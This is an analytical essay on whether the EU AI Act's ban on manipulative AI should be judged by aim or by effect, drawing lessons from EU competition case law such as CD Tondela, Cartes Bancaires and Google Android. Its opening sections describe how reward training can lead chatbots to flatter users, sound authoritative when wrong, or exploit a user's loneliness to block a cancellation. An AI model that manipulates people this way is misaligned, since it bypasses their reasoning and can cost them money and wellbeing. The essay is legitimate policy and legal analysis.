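# Judging AI manipulation by aim or by effect: lessons from competition law

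## Manipulation, trained AI systems and the two legal tests

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned a short list of practices. The first is manipulation, which covers AI systems that use certain underhand techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting how people behave in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. EU competition law, which covers cartels and other conduct that weakens rivalry between firms, uses very similar wording. It has long prohibited agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition, and the courts have spent decades working out what each half of that phrase requires.

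The comparison matters most for manipulation that nobody planned. A company may train a chatbot to be helpful and popular, and the chatbot may learn to play on people's fears because doing so scored well in training. This is training-emergent manipulation, meaning manipulative behaviour that a system acquires in training although no developer or operator sought it. Competition law has much experience with unintended harm. It is less clear how much of that experience helps here, because a person's decision is very different from a market.

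### Manipulation and its neighbours

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation more narrowly than everyday speech, where the word can mean almost any influence the speaker dislikes. The study defines persuasion broadly, as any influence directed at changing what someone believes or does. Manipulation is the harmful part of persuasion, which works by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. The manipulator may exploit a known bias in human thinking or misrepresent the facts the person reasons from.

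An example helps distinguish manipulation from related behavior. Someone wants to cancel a subscription and has to do it through the company's chatbot.

- Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's own scrutiny. The chatbot points out that the user opened the app on 25 days last month and that paying per visit would cost more.
- Manipulation gets around that scrutiny. The user once mentioned being lonely, and the chatbot brings up how empty the evenings were before they joined.
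- Deception is a special case of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The chatbot invents a cancellation fee.
- Coercion cuts the options down until only one is acceptable. The chatbot withholds the user's stored photographs unless they renew.
- Nudging changes how the options appear and leaves them all open. The form arrives with "keep my plan" already ticked, and one click unticks it.

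Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that coercion leaves the victim's ability to decide intact. The user who pays to get the photographs back is still reasoning well. Manipulation damages the ability to decide, and it can do so without false statements. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from flying can talk about real recent crashes.

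Even so, the boundary of manipulation is unclear. A graphic warning about smoking may tell the smoker nothing new and work entirely on the emotions, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that it clearly counts as manipulation. Critics have long suspected some nudges of being manipulative. Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably must, so that a person who notices the influence and goes along with it counts as persuaded. Akbulut and colleagues focus on the damage to reasoning. The lonely subscriber may see exactly what the chatbot is doing and still feel the pull. Akbulut and colleagues' definition can cover that case, but a definition that requires covertness is hard to apply to it. The AI Act is closer to Akbulut and colleagues' view, because its ban depends on whether a technique impairs people's ability to make an informed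 decision. The Act mentions techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", but only as one kind among several.

The word "deliberately" in the DeepMind definition is hard to apply to a system that nobody meant to be manipulative. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong of bypassing someone's reasoning, and on their account every act of manipulation involves it. Outcome harm is the damage that follows only if the manipulation changes the person's beliefs or course of action in a way that goes against their own interests.

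If the subscriber sees through the remark about empty evenings and cancels anyway, there is only process harm. The same is true if the manipulation works and they renew, but the service is good value for them. If they renew and then cannot pay the rent, there is outcome harm as well. The AI Act's ban requires significant harm, so it needs something like this last case, or at least a reasonable likelihood of it. Developers who test a model before release also have a practical reason to care about process harm, because they can observe what the model writes at that stage, whereas damage in people's lives shows up later and may never be traced.

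### How a chatbot learns what nobody specified

Today's chatbots run on language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers in two broad stages.

The first stage is text prediction. The training program takes a passage from an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing and gives the model the opening words. The model assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that might come next. Given "The capital of France is", an untrained model assigns these probabilities more or less at random. The program compares them with the word that really follows and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "Paris" more probable. After an immense number of such corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of text. The collection includes novels about swindlers, advertising copy and lovers' quarrels,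 so the model also learns how manipulative people write. Carroll and colleagues call this imitation the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a language model, and add that filtering out the examples is hard because manipulation can be subtle.

A pure text predictor makes a poor assistant. Give it a question and it may well continue with three more questions. So developers train it further, using a reward: a score that training teaches the system to increase. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in outline it goes like this:

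1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people pick the one they prefer.
2. A second model learns from many such choices to predict how much people would approve of any given answer. Its prediction serves as the reward.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the second model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot's numbers so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

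Companies can build rewards from other signals as well, such as clicks, viewing time or whether a piece of computer code passes its tests.

Developers often write guidelines for how the chatbot should behave, and they can work those guidelines into the scoring. But the training program responds only to the score. The developer wants answers that serve people well, and uses how much people like the answers as a stand-in for that. Most of the time the same answers do both, but when they don't, training favors the answers people like.

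If a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound, one answer might list the weaknesses, while another is warm and confident and doesn't mention them. If raters prefer the warm answer 55 times in 100, training on many thousands of comparisons pushes the model towards flattery, even though no one decided that it should flatter people and no individual rater need notice a pattern. Carroll and colleagues discuss a possible real example. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because raters who miss the error approve of authoritative language. The same paper describes a similar risk for recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show people on a video or social media site. A system rewarded for engagement could increase its reward by steering a viewer into a very long series, because people who have already put in hours are reluctant to stop.

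This is an argument that manipulation can arise, but it does not establish how often. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, a system has an incentive for any behaviour that raises its reward in training, but it may never act on that incentive if it has too little data or training. The worry grows as systems play a larger role in people's lives. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect people to use assistants as counsellors and companions, and for help choosing life goals. They warn that the human-like conversation and close personalisation that make these assistants useful also leave people open to inappropriate influence.

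People can also use a chatbot to manipulate others on purpose, for instance in a disinformation campaign. That case is easier for a rule about aims, because somebody wanted the result. People can still be responsible when nobody planned to manipulate, since someone chose the reward and someone released the system. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers must answer for safety even as their systems become harder to predict. It is unclear which test a law should apply to the people who make these decisions.

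### Two similar phrases

EU competition law exists to make companies compete equally and fairly on their merits, which benefits consumers and businesses. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces it with national competition authorities, according to its *Competition* page.

The phrase "object or effect" comes from Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The article concerns coordination between independent firms. The European Commission describes cartels, in which competitors fix prices or share out the market, as the most flagrant example of a breach. The AI Act's ban on manipulation is in Article 5(1)(a). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 2026, added two bans on sexual imagery to Article 5 but did not change the wording on manipulation.

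| | Article 101(1) TFEU | Article 5(1)(a) AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct in question | Agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" | Marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" |
| The two tests | "object or effect" | "with the objective, or the effect" |
| What the tests refer to | "the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition" | "materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group of persons" |
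| Further conditions | The conduct may affect trade between member states | People's ability to make an informed decision suffers appreciably; they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |

Both provisions join their tests with "or". In competition law, this means that either a restrictive object or a restrictive effect is enough, and a court that finds a restrictive object need not examine the effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026), the EU's highest court, repeated both points in its *CD Tondela* judgment.

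The likeness has limits. Article 101 needs at least two firms acting together, and a manipulative chatbot usually has one company behind it. In that respect it looks more like a matter for Article 102 TFEU, which prohibits abuse of dominance, meaning conduct by a firm with great market power that distorts competition, but Article 102 does not contain the phrase "object or effect". The two laws also differ in purpose. Article 101 protects competition, while the AI Act's bans protect the individual's autonomy, according to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator.

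The word "objective" is easy to misread because the AI Act and competition law use it differently. In the AI Act it is a noun and means a goal. In competition law the matching noun in the treaty is "object", and "objective" is often an adjective that means, roughly, "as seen from outside". *CD Tondela* is an example. In April 2020, while the pandemic was holding up the season, Portuguese football clubs agreed not to hire one another's players if those players had ended their contracts because of the disruption. To decide whether such an agreement has a restrictive object, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires judges to identify its "objective aims", meaning what the conduct is directed at, judging by its content and context. What the people behind it wanted or foresaw is their subjective intention, and the Court held that the lack of a subjective intention to restrict competition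 is "not decisive".

One agreement can have several objective aims, meaning aims that don't depend on what the people who made it were thinking. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-133/24* (2026), describes the clubs' agreement as having an objectively anticompetitive aim in recruitment and another aim, keeping squads stable in case play resumed, that was "objectively favourable to competition".

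However, the same judgment uses "objectives" as a noun for what an agreement pursues, and then examines those objectives by looking for objective aims. So the noun in the AI Act does not prove that lawmakers meant a goal in somebody's head, nor does the resemblance to competition law prove that they meant an aim judged from the outside.

If nobody meant a system to manipulate, should a rule look at what the system is directed at, what it does to people, or both? Suppose the developers of the cancellation chatbot rewarded it for keeping customers, and no instruction or memo mentioned loneliness. If "objective" in the AI Act means what the company's staff wanted, the chatbot doesn't meet that half of the test, and the case depends on showing how the conversations affected customers' decisions. If it means what the system is directed at, judged from outside, a regulator could try to build a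 case from the reward and the chatbot's replies before many customers are harmed. But the regulator would have to explain how to infer an aim from a model made up of several billion numbers.

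## Restriction by object: judging conduct by its type

Competition authorities have long faced a version of that problem. When ten companies sign an agreement, their managers may have different aims, and some may only want to survive a bad year. EU courts mostly look at the type of agreement rather than at those aims. If that type is by its nature harmful enough to competition, the agreement is a restriction by object, and the authority doesn't have to prove its effect on the market.

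Paragraphs 36 to 51 of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), the case about the Portuguese football clubs, set out the test most usefully.

### The test, step by step

A court looks at an agreement's object first and turns to its effects only if it finds no anticompetitive object. Stopping at the first stage saves the authority a great deal of work, so the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets "restriction by object" strictly. In *Cartes Bancaires* (2014), a case about bank card fees, it explained that a loose reading would excuse the European Commission from proving the effects of agreements that nobody has shown to be harmful by nature.

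Cartels are the clearest examples of restrictions by object, because they tend to push prices up or output down. Less blatant agreements, such as one that shuts a competitor out of the market, can also count, but the authority then has to show what the Court of Justice calls a "manifest anticompetitive rationale".

To classify a particular agreement, a court examines three things:

1. Content: what did the firms promise to do, and do those promises have the features of a harmful type of coordination?
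2. Economic and legal context: what are the products, and how does the market really work? For cartels this step can be brief. For less blatant agreements it has to go deeper, and may take in the sector's regulations and institutions.
3. Objective aims: what is the agreement directed at, as far as competition is concerned?

None of these steps requires proof of effects, whether actual or potential, good or bad. But the court must give precise reasons why the conduct is harmful enough to count as a restriction by object.

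The third step can be answered from the terms of the agreement, although it sounds like a question about motive. In *CD Tondela*, the Portuguese judges inferred the aim of restricting recruitment from those terms, and the Court accepted that. An agreement between clubs not to hire certain players aims to reduce hiring, whatever the club presidents had in mind. Neither the pursuit of legitimate goals nor the lack of a subjective intention to restrict competition is decisive.

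Intention still has a minor role as evidence. The Court of Justice held in *Cartes Bancaires* that authorities may take the parties' intention into account, although they don't need it, and that intention alone cannot establish an anticompetitive object. A memo about crushing a rival can therefore support a case that already rests on the agreement's terms and context.

"Aim versus outcome" is an imperfect translation of "object versus effect", because both object and effect concern harm to competition. The court infers that harm from the type of conduct when it finds a restriction by object, whereas someone has to show the harm in the particular case to establish a restriction by effect. Hausfeld's *Restrictions of competition by object* quotes Michal Bobek, who wrote as an Advocate General, a member of the Court who gives independent advice on how to decide a case. Bobek said the two are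 "not ontologically different", since both restrict competition. Cuatrecasas' *Budapest Bank and the dichotomy between restrictions by object and by effect* describes the difference as procedural.

If regulators applied the same approach to the subscription chatbot, they would start with the type of practice rather than what its developers hoped for. They would ask whether rewarding a chatbot for keeping customers, and then making customers go through it to cancel, is by nature harmful to people's decisions.

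### Good motives: the Irish beef processors

In 1998 a study for the Irish government and the beef industry concluded that Ireland had too many beef processors. It recommended cutting the number from 20 to between four and six, with those that stayed compensating those that left. A ministerial task force reached similar conclusions a year later. In 2002 the ten principal processors, with about 93% of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society and drafted a plan to remove about a quarter of the industry's capacity, the equivalent of 420,000 cattle a year.

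The plan would pay some processors to close. They would take their plants out of use or sell them outside the island of Ireland, keep the land out of beef processing for five years, and not compete with the remaining processors for two years. The remaining processors would fund this through a levy of €2 for each animal up to their usual volume and €11 for each animal above it. A company that normally slaughtered 100,000 cattle would owe €200,000 for those and another €110,000 for the next 10,000.

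The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008). The society argued that it wanted to make the industry more competitive and that the remaining plants could meet demand. The Court held that even if the processors had no subjective intention of restricting competition and only wanted to remedy a crisis, this was "irrelevant" to whether the agreement had a restrictive object.

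The Court looked instead at how the plan worked. It let processors pursue better profits without having to compete harder or merge. The €11 levy discouraged the remaining companies from growing beyond their usual volume. The restrictions on the closed plants kept newcomers out, because building a plant costs much more than taking over an existing one. On this basis the Court found a restriction by object, without making any finding about what had happened to beef prices or output.

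The processors could still raise the crisis at a later stage, under Article 101(3). This provision exempts an agreement that improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and the firms cannot eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The Court's language has softened since 2008, from "irrelevant" to "not decisive". The football case shows why the change might matter.

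### How context can displace the label: Portuguese football

On 12 March 2020 the Portuguese league suspended the season with ten fixtures still to play in each of its top two divisions. Roughly a third of the players had contracts ending on 30 June, according to Wolters Kluwer's *No-Poach Agreements and the “by object” v “by effect” Clásico*, a commentary on the case. The league and the players' union agreed on extending contracts but not on pay. On 7 April the presidents of the first-division clubs met by video and announced the no-hire agreement. Second-division clubs joined them the next day.

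The Portuguese competition authority suspended the agreement that May. In April 2022 it fined 31 clubs for a restriction by object, according to *When Is a No-Poach Agreement a ‘By-Object’ Restriction?* by the law firm Clifford Chance.

The content of the agreement seems to count against the clubs. Clubs need footballers to produce matches, and the Court of Justice compared a promise not to hire them to competitors dividing up their sources of supply, which Article 101 expressly lists as a prohibited practice. Players who cannot credibly threaten to leave also have less bargaining power, so the agreement could hold down their pay. According to the law firm Ashurst, the European Commission argued that the agreement was a restriction by object "irrespective of the economic context".

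But the Court held that an agreement's content is never enough on its own to make it a restriction by object. Football clubs depend on their rivals in a way that beef processors don't, because a league works only if its teams have a reasonably equal chance. In spring 2020 nobody knew when the season would resume or whether players would still be under contract when it did. A rich club could have hired players away from clubs that were still competing against it for the same title. The Court held that the pandemic did not in itself excuse the agreement, but that the national court had to take these circumstances into account.

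The agreement's second aim, keeping squads stable, was therefore relevant. Stable squads protected competition on the pitch. The Court contrasted this aim with legitimate aims that are neutral for competition, which do not help an agreement in the same way.

The beef processors also claimed that their plan would make the industry more competitive, and it is harder to say why that aim didn't help them. The most likely explanation is that their plan replaced rivalry between processors with payments to leave the industry, while the clubs' agreement, according to the Portuguese court, allowed a contest to continue that would otherwise have lost its meaning. The distinction is narrow, and a cartel with good legal advice would try to make its agreement resemble the clubs'.

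The Court ruled that national courts must treat an agreement like the clubs' as a restriction by object unless a specific examination of its content, aims and context shows why they should not. It left that examination to the Portuguese court. If the agreement is a restriction by object, it can be exempted only under Article 101(3). If it restricts competition only by effect, the clubs can also argue that it was a necessary and proportionate way to protect the regularity of the sporting competition, which the Court accepts as a legitimate public interest.

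Commentators disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Competition Bulletin's *Tondela* (2026) reads it as placing the clubs' agreement among the manifestly harmful ones, close to cartels, while still allowing context to show that it isn't a restriction by object. Clifford Chance places the agreement among the less blatant ones, which always get a fuller examination. The judgment doesn't expressly settle the question. If the first reading is right, context can displace the by-object label even for conduct near the core of the prohibition. Competition Bulletin also warns that closer study of context could hurt firms by revealing more agreements that deserve the label.

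Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou advised the Court in 2025 that the clubs' agreement was not a restriction by object, because its real purpose was to protect the fairness of the contest. The Wolters Kluwer commentary raises a deeper objection, that this reasoning mixes harm in one market, where clubs hire players, with benefits in another, where they sell football. It argues that benefits should be weighed under Article 101(3), and that weighing them earlier, under Article 101(1), upsets the balance between the two parts of the article. The Court was more cautious than Emiliou, but it did consider the sporting benefit at the earlier stage.

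### How much experience is enough

The test depends on knowing which types of conduct are harmful. In *Cartes Bancaires*, the Court of Justice wrote that "experience shows" that price-fixing reduces production and raises prices. There was no comparable experience with the card fees at issue in that case.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment in Case C-67/13 P Groupement des cartes bancaires (CB) v Commission* (2014) describes three measures that the French card association, whose members were banks, adopted in 2002. Members that issued many cards but signed up few shops to accept them had to pay a fee. New members paid a membership fee, with a supplement if they had more than a certain number of cards. Previously inactive members paid for each card they issued. The Commission saw the measures as a way to hold back newcomers, who had to either pay or issue fewer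 cards. It found a restriction both by object and by effect, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the finding on object.

The Court of Justice set that judgment aside. A payment card is useful to shoppers only if shops accept it, and shops accept it only if enough shoppers carry it. The fees could be a way of making banks contribute to signing up shops when they were benefiting from other banks' efforts to do so. The Court of Justice accepted that the fees might hinder newcomers or even drive them out of the system. But the General Court had shown only that the fees were capable of restricting competition, without explaining why they were harmful enough to be a restriction by object. In examining the banks' practical options, it had strayed into assessing the fees' potential effects.

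The Court accepted the banks' argument about object and sent the case back, but in 2016 the General Court upheld the Commission's decision again, this time because of the measures' effects (Canapa, 2016, *Groupement des Cartes Bancaires (referral to the General Court)*).

*Budapest Bank* (2020) made the role of experience more explicit. Hungarian banks had agreed on a uniform interchange fee, the amount that a shop's bank pays to the customer's bank on each card purchase. Although this looks like price-fixing, the agreement might have kept the fees from rising too high, according to De Bandt's *Stricter conditions for finding a restriction of competition "by object"*. Lexxion's *Restrictions of competition by object and multi-sided platforms* raises the possibility that it also encouraged Visa and MasterCard to compete on other terms. The Court held that, if so, the agreement could not be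 classed as a restriction by object and its effects would have to be examined.

The Court also required "sufficiently reliable and robust experience" before a court concludes that a type of agreement is harmful by nature. Bobek had doubted whether the earlier decisions on interchange fees met that standard, and the Court took a similar approach, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's *ECJ tightens preconditions for finding by object antitrust law infringements*.

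A drawback of a strict experience requirement is that the first cases of a new practice have no experience to draw on. Another Advocate General, Athanasios Rantos, argued in 2023 that relying on experience would be "tantamount to obstructing" the discovery of new kinds of restriction. In *The Object Identity* (2024), Giorgio Monti, a professor of competition law at Tilburg, argues that this is exaggerated. He thinks the requirement only slows authorities down, since they can examine the first few cases of a new practice by their effects and stop doing so once the pattern is clear.

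Monti's sequence seems workable where effects can be proved in the early cases. It is less useful if the effects of a new practice are very hard to measure, because the experience may then never accumulate. For manipulative chatbots, it would mean proving how the first few affected people's decisions before presuming anything about the rest. It is also unclear how firmly the Court still requires experience. The Court gave it a prominent place in *Budapest Bank* but did not mention it when setting out the test in *CD Tondela*.

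### A rule, a standard or a presumption

Monti complains that the Court wants restriction by object to be both a rule and a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, is easier to apply and to predict, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, can better account for conditions like an icy road. The Court reserves the label for certain types of agreement, which sounds like a rule, but then tells judges to study the real conditions of the market, which is a standard.

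Others made similar complaints before *CD Tondela*. *Restrictions by object duck and elephant hunting with the Court of Justice* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2014) compares identifying a restriction by object to the "elephant test", for things that are hard to describe but easy to recognise. Outside the most obvious cartels, decisions based on experience and intuition can seem arbitrary.

Looking closely at context makes judging by object less intuitive, but brings it nearer to an analysis of effects. Competition Bulletin traces the Court's wording on the market's "structure and functioning" to *Allianz Hungária*, an earlier judgment that critics attacked for blurring object and effect. Some said the Court had taken the words from cases about effects. The wording is now well established, and a court that examines structure and functioning in depth will have done much of the work needed for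 an effects case. Monti gives the example of *Lundbeck*, in which a drug company paid to delay cheaper copies of its medicine. The company complained that the Commission was using the object label to avoid factual analysis, though the Commission's decision is more than 400 pages long.

Bobek's opinion in *Budapest Bank* offered a way to separate the two elements. An authority would first ask whether the agreement belongs to a category that people commonly accept, from experience, as harmful. Bobek compared this step to recognising a fish by its look and smell. The authority would then do a "basic reality check", looking at the context for anything that casts doubt on that classification for this agreement.

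For the Portuguese clubs, a promise between competitors not to hire players would satisfy the first step, and the suspended season would be considered in the second, the reality check. The length of that check would depend on the case, and it could sometimes be nearly as thorough as an analysis of effects. But Bobek thought the two would still differ, because only an effects case requires proof that the conduct caused a net harm. Monti thinks this overstates what effects cases require, since authorities sometimes step in before any harm has occurred.

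Monti reads restriction by object as a rebuttable presumption. Once the authority shows that an agreement is of a harmful type, the firms may try to show that this conclusion is wrong in their case. This reading draws on *Super Bock* (2023), about a Portuguese drinks company that dictated minimum resale prices to its distributors. The Court held that benefits to competition could raise reasonable doubt about whether an agreement was a restriction by object if they were proven, relevant, intrinsic to the agreement and significant enough.

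Monti likes the presumption but not the kind of evidence that *Super Bock* allows against it. If firms can cite an agreement's benefits to avoid having it classed as a restriction by object, it is hard to see what purpose Article 101(3) still serves. Monti would let them show only that the expected harm is unlikely. A drinks company might point out that its distributors' customers could easily switch to another brand. It could raise any benefits only at the exemption stage.

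*CD Tondela* came two years after Monti's article and supports it only in part. The Court ruled that courts must apply the label "unless" there are specific reasons not to, which has the form of a presumption. But it did not say that the clubs must supply those reasons, and it considered a benefit to competition, which is the kind of evidence Monti wanted to exclude.

US antitrust law has a harsher version of restriction by object. Some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, are illegal "per se", and defendants cannot escape liability by showing that theirs did no harm. US courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by examining how they affect competition. The stricter category depends on experience, as in *Budapest Bank*, because American judges reserve it for restraints that they know well enough to predict would fail the rule of reason. Monti explains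 that the per se rule creates an irrebuttable presumption, while firms in the EU can always contest a finding of restriction by object.

Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, who writes about competition law on the blog Chillin'Competition, thinks much of the criticism comes from confusing EU and US law. In *Thoughts on Case C‑2/24 P, Teva* (2025), he argues that the idea of the object category as a "shortcut" comes from the United States, and that EU law never guaranteed that proving an object would be easy. Looking at an agreement in context to find its rationale differs from establishing how it affected, or would affect, the market.

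An example is *Teva*, another case about payments to delay cheaper medicines. The question was whether the deals had any plausible explanation other than restricting competition. The companies complained that the lower court had improperly analysed the deals' effects by considering the incentives they created. The Court of Justice disagreed. If a company earns more by staying out of a market than by entering it, that helps to show the payment's purpose, and a court doesn't need to calculate what prices would have been without the deal.

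That answers the claim that object and effect have become the same thing, but the two are still hard to separate in practice. In *Cartes Bancaires*, even the General Court moved from one to the other without noticing. An authority bringing an object case may still have to study the market, the firms' incentives and the possible innocent explanations, and write hundreds of pages about them, but it doesn't have to prove the effects themselves.

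## Restriction by effect and abuse without intent

An authority that can't show a restrictive object has to prove a restrictive effect, as the Commission eventually did in *Cartes Bancaires*. The effect test takes more evidence, but it seems more natural for harm that nobody planned because it starts from the harm.

### What an effects case requires

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement restricts competition by effect if it has, or is likely to have, an appreciable adverse impact on price, output, quality, variety or innovation. The agreement must also make firms less independent, by limiting what they may do in the market or by changing their incentives.

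Suppose two makers of hearing aids start producing their main chip together. To challenge the deal by its effects, an authority would need to establish:

1. A theory of harm, meaning the mechanism by which the conduct hurts consumers. The chip might make up most of the cost of a hearing aid. Once both firms pay the same for it, they can more easily settle on the same high price without ever discussing it.
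2. A counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the deal. If neither firm could have made the chip alone, they gave up no competition by making it together. The deal will then generally not restrict competition, unless milder terms would have been enough.
3. Market power, which is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, for some time and still profit. Article 101 requires less of it than Article 102.
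4. An appreciable effect. The Commission normally disregards agreements between competitors with a combined market share of 10% or less. A larger share doesn't create a presumption of harm, and restrictions by object get no such exemption.

The counterfactual is difficult because nobody can observe it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which cover dominant firms, authorities often compare the market before and after the conduct instead. This comparison can overstate or understate the harm. If a hearing aid cost €1,000 before a deal and €1,080 a year later, the deal seems to have added €80. But if a shortage of materials would have pushed the price to €1,050 anyway, the deal added only €30. And if the price stays at €1,000 when competition would have brought it down to €900, customers are paying €100 too much even though the comparison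 shows no change.

When other changes in the market matter this much, an authority may need to build a hypothetical scenario that includes them. The European Commission thinks one credible scenario can be enough. The cancellation chatbot raises the same difficulty, because some customers who renew after talking to it would have renewed anyway.

### Capable of harm, likely to harm, has harmed

The word "effect" suggests something that has already happened, but competition law also covers effects that have not. It helps to separate three standards:

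- Conduct has harmed competition if the market really did turn out worse than it would have been without it.
- Conduct is likely to harm competition if the evidence supports a forecast that it will.
- Conduct is capable of harming competition if it could do so under the conditions that existed when the firm adopted it.

Under Article 101, actual or likely harm is enough. Article 102 is less demanding, since an authority need only show that the conduct was capable of causing harm. Courts often call any effect short of actual harm "potential", which blurs the line between conduct that is likely to cause harm and conduct that is only capable of it.

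Even under a test of capability, the European Commission accepts that the effects must be more than hypothetical and that a practice which was only planned cannot be an abuse. An authority also cannot rely on what the conduct might have done in different market conditions. But a dominant firm can't clear itself just by showing that no rival has left the market, since rivals may not have reacted as it expected, or it may have failed to carry out its strategy fully. It would have to show that the harm didn't occur because the conduct was incapable of causing it.

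Transcripts in which the cancellation chatbot plays on loneliness might show that it is capable of distorting decisions. A trial with a few thousand customers might show that it is likely to distort them. To show that it has distorted them, someone would have to compare customers who used the chatbot with similar customers who could cancel in one click. The AI Act's phrase "reasonably likely", which applies to significant harm, sounds closer to the middle standard, likelihood, than to capability.

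### Abuse as an objective concept

An Article 102 case may involve no agreement to examine. In its guidelines, the European Commission describes abuse as an objective concept, so an authority does not have to show that the firm intended to distort competition. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but on this point the Commission relies on several judgments, including *Tomra* (2012).

Tomra, a Norwegian company, made the machines that take back empty bottles in supermarkets. The Commission found that its exclusivity deals and rebates shut out rival manufacturers. Tomra complained that the Commission had ignored internal documents showing that it meant to compete on the merits, by offering customers something better or cheaper. The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to establish intent, and that even proof that Tomra meant to compete on the merits would not show that there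 was no abuse.

This is strict, but it applies only to firms with great market power. The courts say such a firm has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition, because its presence has already weakened the market. It may have to avoid practices that a smaller competitor could lawfully use.

A harmful effect alone is still not enough to prove abuse. As a rule, the authority must show that the conduct departed from competition on the merits and was capable of excluding rivals or holding them back. A firm that drives rivals out by making a much better product acts lawfully. The European Commission lists some signs that a firm has departed from competition on the merits, such as misusing legal proceedings, giving public authorities misleading information, or preventing consumers from choosing products on their merits.

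So competition law can do without a requirement of intent partly because the means used also matter. A similar rule for chatbots would need a comparable test of the means. A chatbot that explains clearly why a subscription is good value will also change some people's decisions, and a rule based only on changed decisions would treat that explanation like the remark about lonely evenings.

### Where intent still counts

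As under Article 101, intent can still serve as evidence. The European Commission mentions internal documents that reveal a plan to eliminate competition, and concrete threats to exclude a rival. Good intentions, however, don't rule out an abuse. This asymmetry makes some sense if one treats the documents as predictions. Managers usually know their market well, so when they write that a rebate will keep a competitor out of supermarkets, they are probably right. A memo about wanting to compete fairly contains no comparable information about what the rebate will do.

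For one form of predatory pricing, however, intent is a condition. Predatory pricing means selling below cost to weaken rivals. The test uses two measures of cost. Average variable cost covers costs that rise with each extra unit, such as materials. Average total cost also includes a share of fixed costs, such as the factory.

Suppose a dominant firm makes a machine with a variable cost of €60 and a total cost of €100. If it charges €50, it loses €10 more with every machine it sells. The European Commission treats such a price as predatory because it presumes that the firm's only economic goal is to eliminate its competitors. If the firm charges €80, each sale contributes €20 towards the cost of the factory, which might be sensible for a firm with spare capacity. That price is predatory only if it is part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition.

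At €50 the authority can infer the aim from the figures, but at €80 the figures fit both an innocent firm and a predatory one, so the law uses the firm's plan to tell them apart. That test may not be available when a trained system produces ambiguous behaviour that nobody planned.

### Google Android: using people's habits as evidence

The recent case on Google's phone software shows how an authority can prove effects that arise through the choices of millions of people. In 2005, Google bought the company behind Android, a phone operating system. By July 2018, about 80% of smart mobile devices in Europe ran Android. Google let others use the basic software freely but controlled its own apps, including the Play Store, from which people download other apps.

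The Commission objected to several conditions. Phone makers could license the Play Store only if they pre-installed Google Search and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser. They also had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google hadn't approved. Separately, Google shared advertising revenue with phone makers and network operators that agreed not to pre-install a rival search service across a whole range of devices.

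In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 the General Court annulled the finding on the revenue-sharing payments and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google lost its appeal on 2 July 2026, according to the Court of Justice's press release *Google Android* (2026).

Much of the dispute was about why people used Google's apps. They could easily download a rival search app or browser for free, but few did. The Commission attributed this to status quo bias, people's tendency to stay with what is already on their phone, while Google argued that people preferred its products. The General Court had accepted an argument similar to the Commission's in 2007, in a case about Microsoft building its media player into Windows.

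In *Google and Alphabet v Commission*, Advocate General Juliane Kokott (2025) lists the evidence for the bias: material from Google, HP, Nokia, Amazon and Mozilla; an analysis by the search company Yandex; and a comparison of Google's revenues from Android and Apple devices. Google also accepted that people were more likely to use an app if it was pre-installed.

In *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), the Court of Justice agreed that the low number of downloads could confirm a bias that the Commission had established from other evidence. Once an authority has shown that conduct distorted how people chose, the firm can't treat those choices as proof that its product was better. The Court acknowledged that separating the bias from the product's own qualities may be impossible in practice. Google therefore had to show that superior quality explained the figures, and it had not done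 so.

This may be the closest competition law comes to manipulation, because the harm to rivals depended on a predictable weakness in how people decide. But the Commission was proving harm to a market, so it didn't have to identify anyone who would have chosen another browser on a phone without Chrome. The AI Act's ban, by contrast, refers to a decision that people would not otherwise have taken, so the same kind of evidence might not be enough.

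### Causation without a full counterfactual

Google also argued that the Commission should have examined whether any realistic alternative would have been better for competition. It said phone makers agreed to pre-installation in return for free software. Without that exchange, Google argued, Android might not have been free and open, and rivals might have had fewer ways to reach users.

The Court of Justice held that the Commission must establish a causal link between the conduct and its anticompetitive effects. The Commission may do so with a range of evidence, which does not always have to include a counterfactual analysis. If Google thought its free licensing model benefited competition, it could raise that as a justification.

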